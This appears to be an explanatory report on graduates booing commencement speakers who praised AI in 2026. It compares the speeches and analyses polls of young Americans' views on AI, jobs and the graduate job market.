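The walkout began as Pichai took the stage, so his speech did not cause it. Bove (2026) reported in *Hundreds of Stanford students walked out of their grad ceremony* that the Stanford chapter of Students for Justice in Palestine had organised it. The group's main complaint was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing and AI software to Israel since 2021. Google has said the contract is not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence.

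The protest did touch on AI. Critics of Nimbus object to the use of AI for facial recognition and tracking, and the group also scorned talk of "rapidly expanding AI" in its statement. But these complaints differ from a fear of losing work. Pro-Palestinian students had also walked out in 2024, when Melinda French Gates spoke, and in 2025, when the swimmer Katie Ledecky did, so some graduates would probably have left whoever was speaking. Stanford's senior class presidents had helped select Pichai, according to Stanford University (2026), but this did not prevent the protest.

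### Other speeches, and the ceremonies since

Of the other speeches, Lisa Su's at MIT is the most useful because she spoke nearly two weeks after Schmidt, when the boos were national news. MIT awarded 3,982 diplomas, according to The Tech's *AMD CEO Lisa Su urges graduates to chase hard problems* (2026). "Technology itself does not decide what the future looks like," she said. "People do." According to an automated summary by Particle News (2026), her first remarks about AI drew an audible reaction that did not derail the speech.

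Audiences were more receptive to speakers who stressed what AI lacks. Alan McKim, the founder of a waste disposal company, told Northeastern graduates that "your character will matter more than your code," and Lee thought messages like this were received best. At Loyola Marymount in Los Angeles, Ben Sherwood, who runs The Daily Beast, said machines "cannot live a human life," according to an extract published by LMU (2026). A columnist in the Seattle Spectator (2026) praised a speaker who tore up his paper and told graduating artists that AI "can't have an original idea".

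Schlott summed up the season by saying that speakers who praised AI were booed and those who disparaged it were cheered. Huang is a major exception. Schlott also thought that the trend started with Caulfield, but Wozniak had spoken about AI a week earlier.

Most of the December ceremonies had not taken place by December 5. The University of Georgia's was due on December 11, with the chancellor of the University of Pittsburgh as its undergraduate speaker (Manibusan, 2026, *University of Pittsburgh chancellor, alumna Joan Gabel to deliver Commencement address*). There seem to have been no reports by then of graduates booing a speech about AI at a fall ceremony. Fall ceremonies are usually smaller and attract fewer famous speakers, so a December without booing would not prove that graduates felt less strongly about AI.

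### What differed

| Speaker | On AI | Campaign beforehand | Hostile reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wozniak | Graduates have "actual intelligence" | None reported | None reported |
| Caulfield | The next industrial revolution | None reported | Boos at that line |
| Borchetta | Rewriting music production | None reported | Boos, loudest after that line |
| Duffey | Not named in published extracts | Petition over AI | Some boos as he began |
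| Huang | Every industry will change | None reported | None reported |
| Schmidt | Will touch every profession | Petition, mainly over a lawsuit | Boos from his entrance |
| Su | People decide the future | None reported | Brief audible reaction |
| Pichai | Not named | Planned walkout over Israel | Walkout as he took the stage |

When students had organised against a speaker, the disruption began before he had said much. Caulfield and Borchetta, who faced no campaign, met it only when they talked about AI. Boos at the start of a speech are therefore more likely to reflect objections to the invitation than boos in the middle, which are more likely to be a response to what the speaker said. At Marquette these are hard to separate, because students objected to the invitation over AI.

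Copying can't be the general cause of the booing. The first two audiences had no clip to copy, and Su's audience let her speak even though they'd had weeks to see the coverage.

A general dislike of technology bosses does not explain who was booed either. Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern, told Fortune that students hear a "corporate mouthpiece narrative" when technology executives promote AI. This may be true of Schmidt. But Caulfield works in real estate and Borchetta in music, and Huang, whose company was then worth more than $5 trillion, had more to gain from AI than any of them. It seems more plausible that graduates forgive a good deal in engineers they admire, such as Wozniak and Huang.

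Graduates' field of study may well have affected how they reacted, as the contrast between Central Florida's artists and Carnegie Mellon's engineers suggests, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Wozniak and Duffey both spoke to graduates from a mix of fields, and one of the Marquette seniors who called Duffey a tone-deaf choice was majoring in computer science. At Harvard, where technology companies recruit heavily, students loudly applauded Ronny Chieng for saying that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI", General reported. Carnegie Mellon also differs from Central Florida in its history with AI and in its graduates' pay, so comparing the two ceremonies cannot show which difference mattered.

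The forecast alone doesn't explain the booing either, since Huang's was at least as sweeping as Caulfield's. But the words did matter. Caulfield's listeners booed one sentence about AI and cheered the next, though nothing else in the arena had changed. Perhaps people react to the same forecast differently depending on how they expect it to affect them. A new roboticist in Pittsburgh could reasonably expect to be the "someone using AI better" in Huang's warning, while a new journalist or film-maker in Orlando had more reason to expect to be replaced.

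## Why graduates booed

The graduates' own explanations mostly fit this idea. Ethan Lubin, 22, who booed Caulfield, had just earned a degree in media production and management and was looking for work as a video editor. In The Star's *Graduates boo commencement speech about AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, he said many of his classmates worried that companies were using AI "to replace artists rather than work alongside them".

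Eight news reports quoted a total of sixteen new or soon-to-be graduates. Only three, including Lubin, said they had booed. Nine others were from Central Florida or Arizona, and most of them were clearly in the audience. The remaining four had studied elsewhere and were reacting to clips and news reports. None of the sixteen came from Middle Tennessee State. Jobs were the most common reason given, mentioned by nine of the sixteen, though reporters chose which remarks to print.

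### Jobs and the worth of a degree

Don Strouble, who was going into journalism, told Knight News that AI had "compromised" his career path and those of his colleagues. Jason Gansham, who graduated at the same ceremony, said AI was eliminating the entry-level jobs his classmates were about to apply for. Kareen Gill, a political science graduate of American University in Washington, told NPR she had already noticed fewer internships and junior jobs, such as answering phones. Sami Wargo, who booed Duffey at Marquette, had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one, according to KSL's *Graduates are booing pep talks on AI at college commencements*. Any of them could be wrong about why jobs were scarce, but their fear was real and gave graduates a reason to boo.

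Max Pascual, who received a fine arts degree at Caulfield's ceremony, raised a different worry, writing to the Times that people who push generative AI "do not understand that artists find the labour fulfilling". If he is right, an illustrator who kept her job and salary could still lose work she finds fulfilling, because she might spend her days correcting a machine's drawings instead of making her own. Retraining her to use AI would not solve that problem and might cause it.

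Other graduates felt let down by their colleges. Penny Oliver, a political science graduate of George Mason University in Virginia, told The Verge that students had spent tens of thousands of dollars on an education that was supposed to bring them more opportunities, only for Schmidt to urge them to embrace a technology "that's going to replace you". Fortune called students' attitudes paradoxical because many of those who dislike AI also use it, but Olivia Malone, the Arizona graduate bound for law school, described a university that was inconsistent too. She complained that students were "penalized for using it" and then had to listen to a champion of AI.

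Some UCF students had the opposite complaint, that they were being pushed to use AI. Emkay Manfull, a freshman in graphic design who refuses to use it, said teachers and visiting speakers had told students all year to use AI or "fall behind". In April The Charge, a student newspaper there, covered a dispute over a class called "Art of AI", which some students feared was teaching them the software at the expense of artistic and technical skills. So Caulfield was repeating a message that part of her audience was tired of hearing, though she presumably thought of it as news about the future.

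### Who gains and who takes the risk

Several graduates objected to the people giving the advice. Oliver said Schmidt could never work again and still live very comfortably. Austin Burkett, a game designer with a new master's degree from New York University, said such speakers did not have to worry about rent or about being replaced. Before graduating, he had found a job working on an app for players of tabletop role-playing games, but some of his classmates had taken short-term work training the AI models that were replacing them.

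Burkett also disliked the phrase "it's just a tool" because he thought it put the blame on the individual. If AI is only a tool, someone who loses work to it seems to have failed to learn to use it, and the employer who cut the work is overlooked. Borchetta and Schmidt both called AI a tool, but so did Arizona's president, Garimella, apparently without being booed.

Burkett's point is stronger against Schmidt's advice than against his forecast. Schmidt's wealth does not make his forecast wrong, and he may well know more about where AI is going than anyone who booed him. But a graduate who takes his advice to get on the rocket ship and chooses badly may lose years of her career, while he loses nothing. Gill said much the same about older people in general, whose remaining working lives AI would affect less.

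A speechwriter whose firm, West Wing Writers, has written commencement speeches for technology executives saw a "disconnect" between the speakers' world and the one graduates were entering. In The Royal Gazette, he advised speakers to acknowledge the difficult road ahead and not to patronise graduates. Schmidt partly did this by calling the graduates' fear rational, but it helped him little, though he also faced the lawsuit.

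Other complaints were about who profits. Gill said AI companies were "making billionaires richer and depleting our environment". Houda Eletr, a communication graduate who booed Caulfield, called her a "corporate mouthpiece" and was angry that Caulfield had held up Jeff Bezos and Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks, as examples to a class of artists and communicators. Pascual thought Walt Disney would have been a better example, though a generic one. Eletr was not a random member of the crowd, since she spoke to Greenberg of Orlando Weekly, a newspaper she had written for.

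Caulfield lost some goodwill by praising billionaires, but the graduates didn't boo until the line about AI, which came well after the tribute to Bezos. "We weren't, like, booing or anything from the start," said Alexander Rose Tyson, an animation graduate.

Strouble also mentioned the environment and people living near data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Maggie Simmons, who was finishing a degree in molecular biology and Spanish at the University of Denver, worried about harm to the planet and to Black and other minority communities. She hadn't attended any of the booed ceremonies, but her gut reaction was that she would have joined in. None of the lines that drew boos was about electricity, water or pollution, so these concerns probably affected how people already felt about AI more than how they reacted to a particular line.

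### Remarks made afterwards

Graduates who told reporters afterward why they booed had time to think of good reasons. Tyson said that when Caulfield started "glazing" AI, slang for praising it too much, the reaction was "sort of like a collective, 'This sucks.'" Many people in the arena may have booed without an argument in mind.

Dillon Delaney's criticism of Caulfield's speech could apply to many graduation speeches. In a syndicated story in the Miami Herald, he said the speech was full of "empty platitudes" and "really had nothing to do with me". He did not think a real estate executive suited his classmates' interests and plans. Braondon Cominksy, who was receiving a master's degree, said the praise of AI had left many graduates upset and uninspired. Wargo said the reminder of uncertainty put a "little dent" in what was supposed to be a celebration.

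Irrelevance alone rarely makes people boo, but it helps explain why graduates minded hearing a forecast at commencement that they might have shrugged off on a podcast. They had to sit through it in front of their families, at a ceremony in their honour.

### The lines that drew boos

| Speaker | Lines that drew boos | Lines that went down better | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caulfield | AI is "the next Industrial Revolution"; it is "in the palm of our hands" | A few years ago AI "was not a factor in our lives" (cheers) | Arts, humanities, communication and media |
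| Borchetta | AI "is rewriting production"; "Deal with it" | "You can hear me now, or you can pay me later" (some laughter) | Media, education and business |
| Schmidt | The "architects" of AI; "every profession"; "It will"; "everything else" | None reported in the AI passages | Whole university |

Most of the booed lines about AI describe it, or the revolution it brings, as changing the world while the listeners can only live with the result. In Borchetta's sentence, AI is rewriting the work that some of his listeners had just spent four years learning. The line that drew cheers in Orlando was the only one in the table that described life without AI.

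All three speakers also reassured the graduates, but mostly after the booing had started. Caulfield said late in her speech that AI would work alongside human intelligence. Borchetta spoke about the lasting value of storytelling after saying "deal with it". Near the end, Schmidt told the graduates that "AI is not taking the future from you", which addressed their fear more directly than anything in his first ten paragraphs. None of the press accounts mentions boos at these lines. Perhaps the crowds agreed with them or had tired of booing. Starting with the reassurance might have helped, but Schmidt's audience was booing before he said anything.

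The other two ceremonies at Middle Tennessee State suggest that talk of change alone did not provoke boos. On Friday Dawn White, a state senator, told graduates to prepare for unexpected challenges and quoted a country song about how nothing stays the same. On Saturday morning Stuart McWhorter, Tennessee's deputy governor, said companies kept asking him where they would find their future workforce, and answered, "it's sitting right here in front of me." MTSU Sidelines reported boos only for Borchetta, who told graduates that afternoon that some of what they had learned might already be out of date. The comparison is rough because the audiences came from different colleges of the university.

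### Did arts graduates boo the most?

The Verge wrote that the strongest reactions in the viral videos came mainly from liberal arts and humanities students. This is consistent with what happened at UCF, where Caulfield spoke to arts, humanities and communication graduates. Lubin said that talking about AI at such a ceremony "can be, you know, a bit rough".

The booing in Arizona fits this explanation less well, because the University of Arizona held one ceremony for all subjects and the booing there was at least as persistent as in Orlando. Borchetta's audience included future teachers and accountants as well as musicians. Unless the arts students in those two crowds did nearly all the booing, people in other fields must have joined in.

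Arts and humanities graduates may have done much of the booing. The biggest boos of Schmidt's speech came when he told people not interested in science that AI would touch their fields too, which is when one would expect those graduates to be loudest. But others may have booed then as well, since he was making a sweeping claim about everybody's work and protesters who had come about the lawsuit were still in the stadium.

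Nobody has given the same speech to different audiences, which a fair test would require. The closest comparison is Huang's speech at Carnegie Mellon, but the university's history with AI also helped him there. Editors probably preferred clips of artists booing AI to clips of accountants doing so, which would make the viral videos overrepresent arts students among those who booed. The evidence supports a weaker claim than The Verge's. Audiences of artists and writers are especially likely to boo praise of AI, but mixed audiences have booed speakers too.

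### How a chorus of boos starts

Gizmodo compared the search for earlier examples of AI booing to tracing a contagion back to its source. Contagion describes how booing spreads within one arena better than how it spread from one college to the next, since the first two audiences reacted independently.

In *Booing* (1993), the sociologist Steven Clayman found that applause usually begins promptly because people decide separately to clap at an obvious point in the speech. Booing is usually delayed because people first monitor those around them so that they can respond together. They may wait because booing alone at a formal ceremony is rude and conspicuous, while clapping alone is only a little embarrassing.

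Caulfield's audience behaved much like this. 404 Media described murmurs and then a pause before the boos. People would have learned from the murmurs that their neighbours were unhappy too, and the pause gave them time to act on it. Tyson recalled that no one person had really started the booing. By then everyone knew that their neighbours felt the same way, and they cheered Caulfield's next sentence so quickly that she could not finish her thought.

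Speakers often set up a contrast and then pause for applause, as Schmidt did after "It will." An audience that does not want to clap can use those few seconds to boo.

How quickly noise spreads through a crowd is easier to measure for applause than for booing. For *The dynamics of audience applause* (2013), Mann, Faria and colleagues filmed 107 students in six groups as each group listened to two short talks. On average, the last person started clapping 2.9 seconds after the first. They compared several explanations, including a tipping point and people copying their immediate neighbours. The best fit was that a silent person's chance of starting rose in proportion to the share of the room already clapping. Where people sat made no difference, probably because they were responding to the overall sound.

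At the rate the researchers estimated, a person has about a one in five chance of starting to clap within the next second when 10% of the room is clapping, and about a two in three chance when half the room is. Applause can spread from a few people because each person who joins makes others more likely to join.

Applause after a talk is expected, however, and nearly everyone is willing to give it, while most of an audience may be unwilling to boo. If the same rule held for boos but only a fifth of the audience would ever join in, booing would take about seven seconds to grow from 1% of the room to 10%, compared with about one second if everybody were willing. It would also never spread beyond that fifth. So a minority can produce a chorus of boos, but contagion cannot turn a contented audience hostile. Nobody seems to have checked whether boos follow this rule in an arena, and the rule comes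 from six groups of fewer than 21 students, far smaller than a stadium crowd.

Two other results suggest caution in comparing the ceremonies. Students who were among the first to clap after one talk tended to be among the first after the next, so the same few people may have started several rounds of booing in Tucson. When Mann and colleagues ran their model thousands of times with identical settings, most rounds of applause lasted 9 to 15 claps per person, but some went past 30. Chance alone could make one crowd boo for twice as long as another that disliked its speaker just as much.

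### What the noise can measure

Loudness is also a poor guide to how many people booed. If ten times as many people boo equally hard, the sound level rises by 10 decibels, which most listeners hear as only about twice as loud. In an arena with 1,500 graduates, somebody looking around could easily tell whether 150 or 1,350 of them were booing, but somebody watching a clip on a phone would find it much harder.

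None of the accounts from Orlando mentions graduates clapping over the boos to support Caulfield's forecast, which may be a sign that few people there felt strongly on her side. People who disagree with a crowd's reaction have a reason to answer it, because their silence may look like agreement. When George H. W. Bush drew applause in the 1988 presidential debates, other parts of the audience hissed and booed within seconds, according to Scienceline's *Televised Debates*. The lack of reported applause in Orlando doesn't show how many graduates were mildly interested, bored or too polite to make a noise.

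Interviews cannot fill this gap, because reporters who cover booing look for people who can explain it. Knight News found that everyone it interviewed held similar views, but it quoted only three people. Graduates who liked the speech were less likely to write to a newspaper about it, and may not have wanted their names next to that opinion in the week the clip was being widely shared.

### Graduates who did not join in

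It is hard to find a graduate who publicly defended any of the booed speeches. Delaney comes closest to a named dissenter. He attended Caulfield's speech and did not boo, but he disliked it and said he understood those who booed. He thought the episode showed a growing divide between how executives and ordinary people feel about AI.

Modar Kajo, 30, who had just earned a film degree at UCF, was more positive about AI. He called it "an extraordinary tool that will forever transform our world", which is close to what Caulfield had said. But he thought it could not create a real-life story that nobody had told before, and he was "still quite happy" about his chances of work for the foreseeable future. Pascual made a similar point, that AI "has not lived or experienced anything", but saw more to fear from it and was angry at the people promoting it.

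Oliver approved of the booing but doubted it would achieve much by itself. She called the clips cathartic, at a time when rich people never seemed to face consequences, and said people would have to get together and decide to do something.

Madison Fuentes, a creative writing graduate of UCF, told News 6 that students had no trouble accepting that AI exists, but found it hard to acknowledge that "it's taking away job opportunities from us." The main defence of Caulfield came from strangers online, some of whom said the graduates were punishing her for telling the truth about a technology that was not going away. That would be a good criticism if the graduates had been denying that AI would matter, but Fuentes's account suggests they weren't.

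## What polls of young Americans show about AI

Reporters quoted only a handful of graduates, but pollsters had asked thousands of young people about AI, and stories about the boos cited several of those polls. The polls leave little doubt that many young Americans worried about AI and jobs. They don't measure reactions to the ceremonies, because all the interviews ended before Caulfield spoke on May 8. None of the polls was limited to the class of 2026. Most covered people up to age 29 or 34, with or without a degree, and one included 14-year-olds.

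### Feelings about AI

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 online between February 24 and March 4, in partnership with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, which invests in education companies. Respondents said how far they agreed that "artificial intelligence makes me" angry, anxious, curious, excited or hopeful. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reported that the share who felt angry had risen from 22% to 31% in a year, while excitement had fallen from 36% to 22% and hope from 27% to 18%. The margin of error was ±3.6 points, so changes this large are very unlikely to be chance.

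Even after the rise, anger was less common than curiosity (49%) or anxiety (42%). It is unclear what people were angry about. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggested that AI was hurting the prospects of entry-level workers. That may explain the anger of older respondents, but 656 of the 1,572 were still at school, many of them years away from a first full-time job. They may have been thinking of their education. Eight in ten respondents thought that AI designed to complete tasks faster would probably make learning harder.

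Between February 27 and March 3, NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters how positive or negative they felt about AI and 13 other subjects, including politicians, parties and institutions. For AI, 26% felt positive, 46% negative and 27% neutral, a net rating of minus 20. Only the Democratic Party and Iran rated lower. In a separate question, 57% said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 34% said the opposite. AI's net rating was minus 44 among voters aged 18 to 34 and plus 2 among men over 50, according to NBC's article on the poll, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted.

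In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, half of US adults said they felt more concerned than excited about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026), a roundup of five years of Pew surveys, repeated the figure in March 2026, and it was still circulating that spring.

### Jobs in general and one's own

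The most pessimistic finding about jobs comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Interviewers phoned 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23 and asked whether advances in AI were likely to mean fewer job opportunities, more, or about the same number. Among those born from 1997 to 2008, whom Quinnipiac counts as Gen Z, 81% expected fewer and 4% expected more. Among all adults, 70% expected fewer, up from 56% in April 2025.

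Young people were less pessimistic about their own prospects. The Harvard Institute of Politics's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 between November 3 and 7, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.94 percentage points. Asked whether AI would "create more opportunities for you or take away more opportunities from you", 44% expected to lose opportunities, 14% expected to gain them, 17% expected no change and 23% were unsure.

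In the same poll, taken six months before the boos, 59% of young Americans called AI a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. Only 26% saw a major threat, while 33% saw a minor one, according to GovTech's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?*

Some coverage of the boos cited a higher figure from this poll, about 70% among college students. Harvard's own summary reports 59% for the whole age group and does not break that question down by education. On the question about opportunities, which it does break down, 45% of students expected to lose out, almost the same share as among all young people. The 70% figure may well be right for students, but it should not be used to describe all young people, because most are not in college.

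Quinnipiac also asked people with jobs whether they were concerned that AI might make those jobs obsolete. Among Gen Z workers, 26% were concerned and 53% were not concerned at all. The question excluded new graduates still looking for work, and many employed people in their early twenties work in shops or restaurants rather than in the career they want.

The answers range from 26% to 81%, depending on the question. Some of this spread comes from wording. Only 3% of Gen Z gave Quinnipiac's interviewers no answer on job opportunities, whereas nearly a quarter of Harvard's respondents chose "unsure", and people who would choose "unsure" often pick a side when that option isn't offered. The questions also differ in substance, since someone can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still expect to get one. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, noticed that Americans in general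 seemed more willing to predict a harder job market than to imagine losing out in it themselves.

Gallup's most quoted figure on work, 48%, covers only respondents who had jobs. That share thought the risks of AI "in the workforce" were greater than the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. Another 15% thought the benefits were greater, and 37% thought the two were about equal. The risks include poor-quality work as well as job losses. Asked which work they would trust more, 69% of the same respondents chose work done without AI, and 28% chose work a person had done with its help.

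### Sampling error in a group of 250

A poll's published margin of error normally applies to the whole sample, and the margin for young people is larger because fewer of them are interviewed. In NBC's poll of 1,000 voters, 25%, or about 250, were aged 18 to 34. For a percentage near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of people. This gives 3.1 points for 1,000 people, the figure NBC published, and 6.2 points for 250.

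A net rating is even less certain, because a voter who switches from positive to negative counts twice. If p is the positive share and q the negative share, the margin of error is 1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n). If 14% of the young voters were positive and 58% negative, their net rating would match the reported minus 44, and the share of neutral voters would be about the same as in the whole sample. The margin would then be 9 points, so the true rating among young voters probably lay between minus 53 and minus 35.

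Even that range is somewhat too narrow. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population, and NBC's 3.1-point margin leaves out the uncertainty this weighting adds. Quinnipiac's 3.3-point margin includes it and is about a quarter larger than the simple formula would give. A similar adjustment would widen NBC's range for young voters to about 11 points either way.

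The gap between young and old is well outside the margin of error. Voters aged 35 and over must have given AI a net rating of about minus 12 for the whole sample to average minus 20. That is 32 points better than the young, and the margin on the difference is roughly 14 points. Smaller gaps are much less reliable. For example, the poll doesn't show that young voters as a whole disliked AI more than women aged 18 to 49 did, whose net rating was minus 41 in NBC's article.

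### Young people and their elders

NBC's result suggests a generation much more hostile to AI than its parents, but the answers to Quinnipiac's questions are more mixed.

| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Born 1997–2008 | 1981–1996 | 1965–1980 | 1946–1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 78% | 81% | 79% | 82% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% | 52% | 57% | 58% |
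| AI will do more harm than good in education | 68% | 66% | 67% | 60% |
| AI will mean fewer job opportunities | 81% | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Oppose military use of AI in surveillance | 58% | 49% | 37% | 36% |
| Worried that AI may make own job obsolete (workers only) | 26% | 34% | 25% | 35% |

General concern about AI hardly varied with age. Gen Z stood out on jobs and even more on the military. 69% of Gen Z opposed letting AI select targets, compared with 51% of all adults. That helps explain why some campus protests against technology executives, such as the Stanford walkout and part of the Arizona campaign, were about military contracts. 26% of Gen Z were "not excited at all" about AI, compared with about a third of Gen X and baby boomers.

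The age gap is wider on questions about the future. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults what effect they expected AI to have over the next 20 years. Among those under 30, 48% expected a negative effect on society, compared with 35% to 39% in the older age groups. In the same group, 37% expected a negative effect on themselves, compared with 28% to 30% in the older groups.

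Some of this gap exists because older people more often say they don't know. When asked about the effect on themselves, 29% of those aged 65 and over were unsure, compared with 12% of those under 30. Excluding those who were unsure, the shares expecting personal harm are nearly the same, at 42% of the youngest group and 39% of the oldest. The gap in expected harm to society shrinks less, to 52% against 44%. Young people also have more at stake over the 20 years the question covers, since a 22-year-old will be working for nearly all of them and a 70-year-old will probably have retired.

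The age groups also differed on creativity, a subject relevant to the arts graduates in Orlando. A fifth of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt their creativity, and a quarter thought they helped. Among people aged 30 to 49, 14% said chatbots hurt and 27% said they helped. Between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI was developing too fast.

### Opinion after May

Pew interviewed 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, about six weeks after the speeches in Orlando and Murfreesboro. It repeated a question it had asked every year since 2021, on whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that, for the first time, a majority of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited. The share who were more excited fell from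 25% in 2021 to 11%.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Until recently, young adults were the age group least worried about AI. In 2023 they were 17 points less likely than people aged 50 to 64 to be mainly concerned about it, but by June 2026 they were eight points more likely. Over those three years, concern rose among young adults and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. People over 65 were still at least as concerned as young adults.

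The boos look more like a result of young Americans' growing concern about AI than a cause of it. In Pew's surveys, concern among under-30s grew by eight points between 2024 and 2025 and by eight again between 2025 and 2026, so it rose no faster in the year that included the ceremonies. Gallup had also recorded a sharp turn in opinion by early March, before the boos. A small jump in May is still possible, because Pew asked the question only once a year and ran its 2025 survey eleven months before the ceremonies.

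The eight-point rise is much less certain than the 16-point rise since 2024. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for the full sample, and separate margins for men, women and supporters of each party, but none by age. If about 500 of the respondents were under 30, the margin on a change between two such surveys would be around 7 points, which an eight-point rise would only just exceed.

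In the same Pew survey, 73% of under-30s expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. The share was nearly the same among people aged 30 to 64. Quinnipiac's poll, by contrast, had found Gen Z ten points more pessimistic about jobs than the next generation up. The difference could come from the 20-year horizon in Pew's question, or from Quinnipiac's small number of young respondents. Most people in every age group that Pew reported expected job losses, including 63% of those over 65.

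### The charge of hypocrisy

Gallup and the Lumina Foundation found that 57% of college students used AI for coursework every week. They surveyed nearly 3,800 students on associate and bachelor's degree courses in the fall of 2025, according to The EDU Ledger's *Lumina Foundation-Gallup Survey Examines AI Use Among College Students*. The share was higher, at 85%, in an Inside Higher Ed survey of 1,038 students that counted any use of generative AI for coursework in the past year, according to Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026).

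These numbers are the basis for calling the graduates hypocrites. If most of a class used AI for its assignments, many of the people who booed Caulfield and Schmidt must have used it. By doing so, they acted as if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An employer who replaces a junior copywriter with software is also saving time and money, and a student who used AI to save time on an essay is in a poor position to object.

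The reasons students give for using AI lend the charge some support. Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI’s growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026) reported that among students who used AI for schoolwork at least monthly, 86% said understanding difficult material was a very or extremely important reason. Saving time followed at 76%, better grades at 70% and preparing for a career at 65%. Most of these students seem to use AI willingly. Their colleges were not making them use it either. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reported that 42% of students said their college discouraged AI in coursework except in a few circumstances, and 11% said theirs banned it.

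Students can use AI and still disapprove of some of its effects. In the Harvard poll, 63% of college students trusted AI for school and work tasks, while 45% expected to lose opportunities because of it. Both views can be right, and the first is a reason for the second, because a student who has seen a chatbot write a decent press release understands better than most people why an agency might hire fewer junior staff. People can also like a product and distrust the company behind it. In a CNN poll from June, reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans said they trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what was best for users.

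Students also have reasons to use AI besides liking it. Suppose a professor gives an A to the top fifth of a class, and AI improves every student's essays but leaves the students knowing less. A student who gave it up alone would fall in the ranking. If everyone gave it up, the ranking would stay roughly the same and they would all learn more. Each student could then sensibly use AI every week while wishing that nobody did. This fits the fear of falling behind that Maitraye Das found among students.

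Employers add to the pressure to use AI. Christina Eid, a business student at American University who runs a yearly survey on AI there, said her generation had no choice but to experiment with it, and that interviewers had asked about her AI skills in all her recent job interviews. In a survey of 483 students at her business school, the share of job interviews that included questions about AI rose from 11.6% to 42.6% in three years. Business students probably get these questions more often than art students. The pressure seems stronger during hiring than on the job, because only 21% of employed Gen Z adults told Quinnipiac they used AI in their jobs, compared with 37% of millennials.

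Pressure to keep up with competitors can explain why a student edits her résumé with a chatbot, but not why people use chatbots for fun, as a third of adults under 30 told Pew they do.

The charge is also weak because the heaviest users and the angriest people are mostly different people. In Gallup's survey of Gen Z, 59% of those who never used AI said it made them angry, compared with 18% of those who used it daily. Never-users were 19% of the sample and daily users 22%, so angry never-users were about 11% of Gen Z and angry daily users about 4%. Since 31% were angry altogether, only about one in eight angry young people used AI every day. More than a third never used it, like Emkay Manfull, the UCF design student who refuses to use AI.

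Those figures don't clear everyone, because about half of the angry respondents used AI sometimes. Gallup's sample also included schoolchildren, and the figures cannot show whether using AI makes people like it or people who dislike AI avoid it. Even among daily users, the share who felt excited fell by 18 points in a year and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11, so many people kept using AI while thinking less of it.

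To distinguish hypocrites from reluctant users, a pollster would need to ask the same people how often they use AI, why, and whether they would accept a rule that also applied to them. Reluctant users should welcome an enforced ban for the whole class, while hypocrites would want to keep using chatbots for their own essays but stop employers from using AI to do the jobs they hope to get. The polls cited after the booing measured use and opinion but did not include a question about such a rule.

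Economists have tested something similar with social media. In a 2023 experiment with more than 1,000 college students, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave the app for four weeks if other students stayed on it. The same users would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave. Many of them used the app every day but would have preferred that it not exist. A version for AI could ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a semester while their classmates kept using them, and then how much they would pay for the whole class to give them up. If students wanted to be paid in both cases, that would suggest they simply valued AI, and the charge would look stronger.

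Neither result would settle whether the graduates were right about jobs. A student who used a chatbot to cheat throughout college could still be right that the same software will make it harder for her to find work.

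## Whether AI is to blame for the graduate job market

The class of 2026 entered a poor job market, though not the worst in recent memory. In the first quarter of 2026, about 5.7% of Americans aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree were unemployed, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Of those with jobs, 41.5% were underemployed, which means they worked in occupations that don't normally require a degree. So about 55% of the recent graduates who were working or looking for work had jobs that normally require a degree.

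College graduates usually have lower unemployment than other workers, but the rate for young graduates was above the national rate, which Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* put at 4.2%. In the same article, the Harvard economist Larry Katz said the market was "clearly feeling like a recession" for young graduates, although the wider economy was not in one. Unemployment was higher still, at 7.2%, among people of a similar age without a four-year degree, according to JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*.

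Some press reports called graduates' unemployment the highest in twelve years, which is plausible only if one excludes the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021. The rate went above 10% in 2020. It was also high in 2021, because NewsNation's *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds* called the 2025 rate, which was close to 6%, the highest since that year. Underemployment was also at its highest since 2020, according to Entrepreneur, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* described its increase over three years as slight.

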